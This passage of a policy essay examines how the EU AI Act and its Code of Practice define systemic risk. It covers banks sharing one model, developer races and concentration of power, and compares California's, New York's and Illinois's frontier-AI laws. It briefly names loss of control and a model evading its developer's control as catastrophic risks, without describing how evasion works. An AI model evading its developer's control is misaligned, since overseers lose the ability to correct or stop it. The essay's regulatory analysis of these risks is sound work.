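Banks may share a model because it is cheap or comes with software they already use. An older model with the same customers would create the same dependence, so it is unclear whether this risk is "specific" to advanced models, as the AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how strictly to read the word. Dependence would not count if "specific" excludes every kind of risk that older models also pose, but it could count if the word only requires a capability that advanced models have, such as producing text.

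Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open wording, but they think an intermediate reading prevails, which requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models. Dependence could then qualify if banks gave the model work that no weaker one could do, but not merely because the model had many customers, however large the possible damage. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, also describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

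If rivals release much better models, a model that banks use may no longer count as one of the most advanced, even though the banks still rely on it and the danger is the same. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem".

This outcome is odd, given how people used the term before the AI Act became law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites a 2023 report in which Maham and Küspert used "systemic risks" for the centralisation of power in a few companies, along with social disruption and ideological uniformity. Dependence was close to the core of their idea of systemic risk.

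The word "specific" in the definition is less of an obstacle for a race between developers, because they are racing to build the most advanced models. But the race is a cause of harm, not itself a harm. *Article 55* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources". A provider might therefore have to consider whether its own haste makes it more likely to lose control of a model, though it would not have to do anything about its rivals' haste.

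### Which criticisms carry over

The objection that a company assesses only its own product applies almost fully to structural risks from AI. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that treating systemic risk as a property of models will lead to technical compliance, with too little attention to the institutions that determine whether harm occurs. In the bank example, the harm depends heavily on whether staff can still process payments by hand.

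The Code is somewhat broader than this suggests, because it lists the number of business users and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. But a provider cannot tell from its own records whether a competitor's model has the same weakness. The AI Office could notice a shared weakness, because every signatory sends it reports. That is a good reason to keep company-level assessments even if they are inadequate by themselves.

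The preference for measurable harms applies less well to structural risks. Under the Code, providers normally set measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities. They may use other criteria only for risks outside the four compulsory ones, and only where tiers don't suit the risk. This favours dangers that a laboratory can test. Yet dependence is easy to measure, at least roughly, by counting customers and checking how quickly they could switch, but nobody has the figures for all providers. To assess ideological uniformity, people would first have to agree on how much variety of opinion a healthy society needs.

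Griffin objects that risk regulation assumes the business will continue. The Code does not assume this for a single model, since Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable, and otherwise it may have to withhold or withdraw the model. The objection is stronger when applied to the development of ever more capable models. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The Code thus treats further progress as something to forecast and prepare for, and signatories never have to ask whether the public wants it.

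A legislature can decide which outcome is unacceptable and leave providers to work out how to prevent it. The European Union did this in its July 2026 amendment, which banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, instead of leaving the matter to company assessments. The ban still involves some risk management, because it also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art.

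### Two wider accounts of systemic risk

Researchers have proposed wider accounts of systemic risk that would include more structural risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risk, drawn from 86 documents selected from 1,781 found in three academic databases. The categories include loss of control, discrimination, economic disruption, environmental damage, harm to animals and the concentration of power.

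The sources include both of the structural risks discussed above, as "Dependency on providers" and "Dangerous development races". Another entry, "Algorithmic monoculture", is the danger that many users rely on the same few models and are all harmed when these fail. Uuk and colleagues find that systemic risks seldom have a single source and usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden accident. They conclude that providers' responsibility should extend beyond narrow risk identification to possible harms to society.

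The taxonomy describes what scholars have written. Uuk and colleagues did not judge how plausible the risks are, and many of the documents had not been peer-reviewed. They also adopted the AI Act's definition but took it to mean large-scale risks to society in general, which does not address the difficulty with the word "specific". An entry in the taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that a danger is likely, or that Article 55 covers it.

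Hacker and colleagues offer criteria instead of a list. Drawing on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they identify four features of systemic risk:

- harm on a large scale;
- collective harm that can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals;
- effects that may be impossible to reverse;
- connections through which one failure can lead to others in ways that are hard to predict.

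They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise. A single model may fail everywhere people use it, as in the bank example. Several models may fail together, perhaps because their developers used similar training data. A platform may amplify what a model produces. Or an institution may build a model into its decisions, as when a police force uses biased predictions to decide where to send patrols.

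Hacker and colleagues' test cases show that whether a harm fits the legal definition can have little to do with its size. Advanced models use far more energy, so they think environmental damage can count as specific to those models. Larger and newer models tend to make fewer factual errors, so false information has only a "narrow road" into the definition, even though more people may believe a polished answer. Hacker and colleagues would remove from the definition both the link to the most advanced models and the requirement of an effect on the EU market.

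This framework works well for dependence because it covers how failures spread. It is less useful for races, since none of its levels covers the pressure that makes a company shorten its tests.

### Whether a longer list answers the critics

A longer list of risks would satisfy critics who want the Code to cover more harms, but it would extend what Griffin and Palumbo object to. One of Uuk and colleagues' categories is profound negative change to "social structures, cultural norms, and human relationships". Adding it to Article 55 would leave the companies that sell chatbots to decide, for example, whether it is a loss if people start to confide in chatbots more than in their families.

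Providers have a stronger conflict of interest when they assess concentration of power. A provider would have to assess the risk that its own success gives it too much power, and then propose measures to limit its growth. Signatories of the Code must already consider this risk, but they have a strong incentive to conclude that their own position is harmless.

More duties could also strengthen the largest providers. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work on how compliance costs can reinforce concentration. A company with thousands of staff can carry out another 13 assessments more easily than a new competitor. The AI Act limits this effect by reserving its heaviest duties for a few models, but a challenger has to start paying for those duties just as it begins to catch up.

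A proposal by Hacker and colleagues would ease the dilemma. They want lawmakers to separate the definition of systemic risk from the decision about which companies have duties under Article 55, and to say openly that a threshold serves practical aims such as sparing small companies. Lawmakers could go further and separate the list of risks from the list of things companies must assess. For example, the AI Office could track dependence across the market while each provider reported only its customers and outages.

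Other authorities could then act without asking a provider to judge its own power. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes "neutrality" duties for dominant model providers, which would have to give competing applications the same quality of service and disclose how they route requests. These duties would apply only where evidence shows that a provider controls access to a market. They would make it harder for the provider to exploit the banks' dependence on one model, but would not reduce that dependence.

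Competition authorities can also look beyond model providers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions the near-monopolies of TSMC in advanced chips and ASML in the machines that make them. Competition law may be harder to reconcile with a remedy for races, because an agreement between rivals to delay releases can resemble a cartel.

The word "structural" can hide responsibility too. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah observed that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Uber's engineers worked under pressure, but managers created some of that pressure and somebody switched off the brake. If providers could blame every rushed release on competition, structural language would depoliticise their choices, much as the language of risk can.

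### Where risk management suits the problem

The case for company-level duties is strongest where people agree on the harm. For example, hardly anyone wants a model to help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The provider can test for this before release, knows its safeguards better than anyone else, and can withhold the model. None of this requires deciding what good public debate looks like. It may also be reasonable to concentrate on a few such dangers first, since a single failure could kill thousands.

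Many specialists support such measures. The 76 experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) rated audits and assessments before release as effective. The survey covered disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health and safety, and discrimination, so its findings count against the view that company measures work only for weapons. However, it recorded expert opinion rather than results, and it had no separate category for races or the concentration of power.

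People who agree about the harm can still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a provider estimates that each year its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 20,000 people, an average of two deaths a year. A stricter filter would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, but it would also refuse 5,000 legitimate questions from vaccine researchers. Better tests could make all these estimates more accurate, but they cannot determine how much medical research is worth giving up, or whether people should accept any avoidable chance of such an attack, however few deaths it would cause on average.

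Under the Code, the provider sets the limit on acceptable risk, adds a safety margin and justifies its choice to the AI Office. A public authority could set the limit instead, as public authorities do for many other dangers. The authority would not know the probabilities any better than the provider does, but voters could hold somebody responsible for the limit.

### The US state laws

Three US states have taken a narrower approach than the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological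 or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The states differ mainly in how they check on companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The AI Act does not require such audits for models with systemic risk.

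California's legislature defined catastrophe itself, while the EU left the definition largely to a code. Companies do not have to define civic discourse or a healthy society. They still choose the thresholds in their own frameworks, so the law sets the size of the harm but lets companies decide what chance of it is acceptable.

A definition this clear leaves out most structural risks. If the 100 banks lost their shared model for a day, the damage might exceed $1 billion, but an ordinary outage is not among the listed events. A race between developers would count only if it led to one of those events. Harms that build up over many years and across many companies are also excluded, because they do not arise from a single incident.
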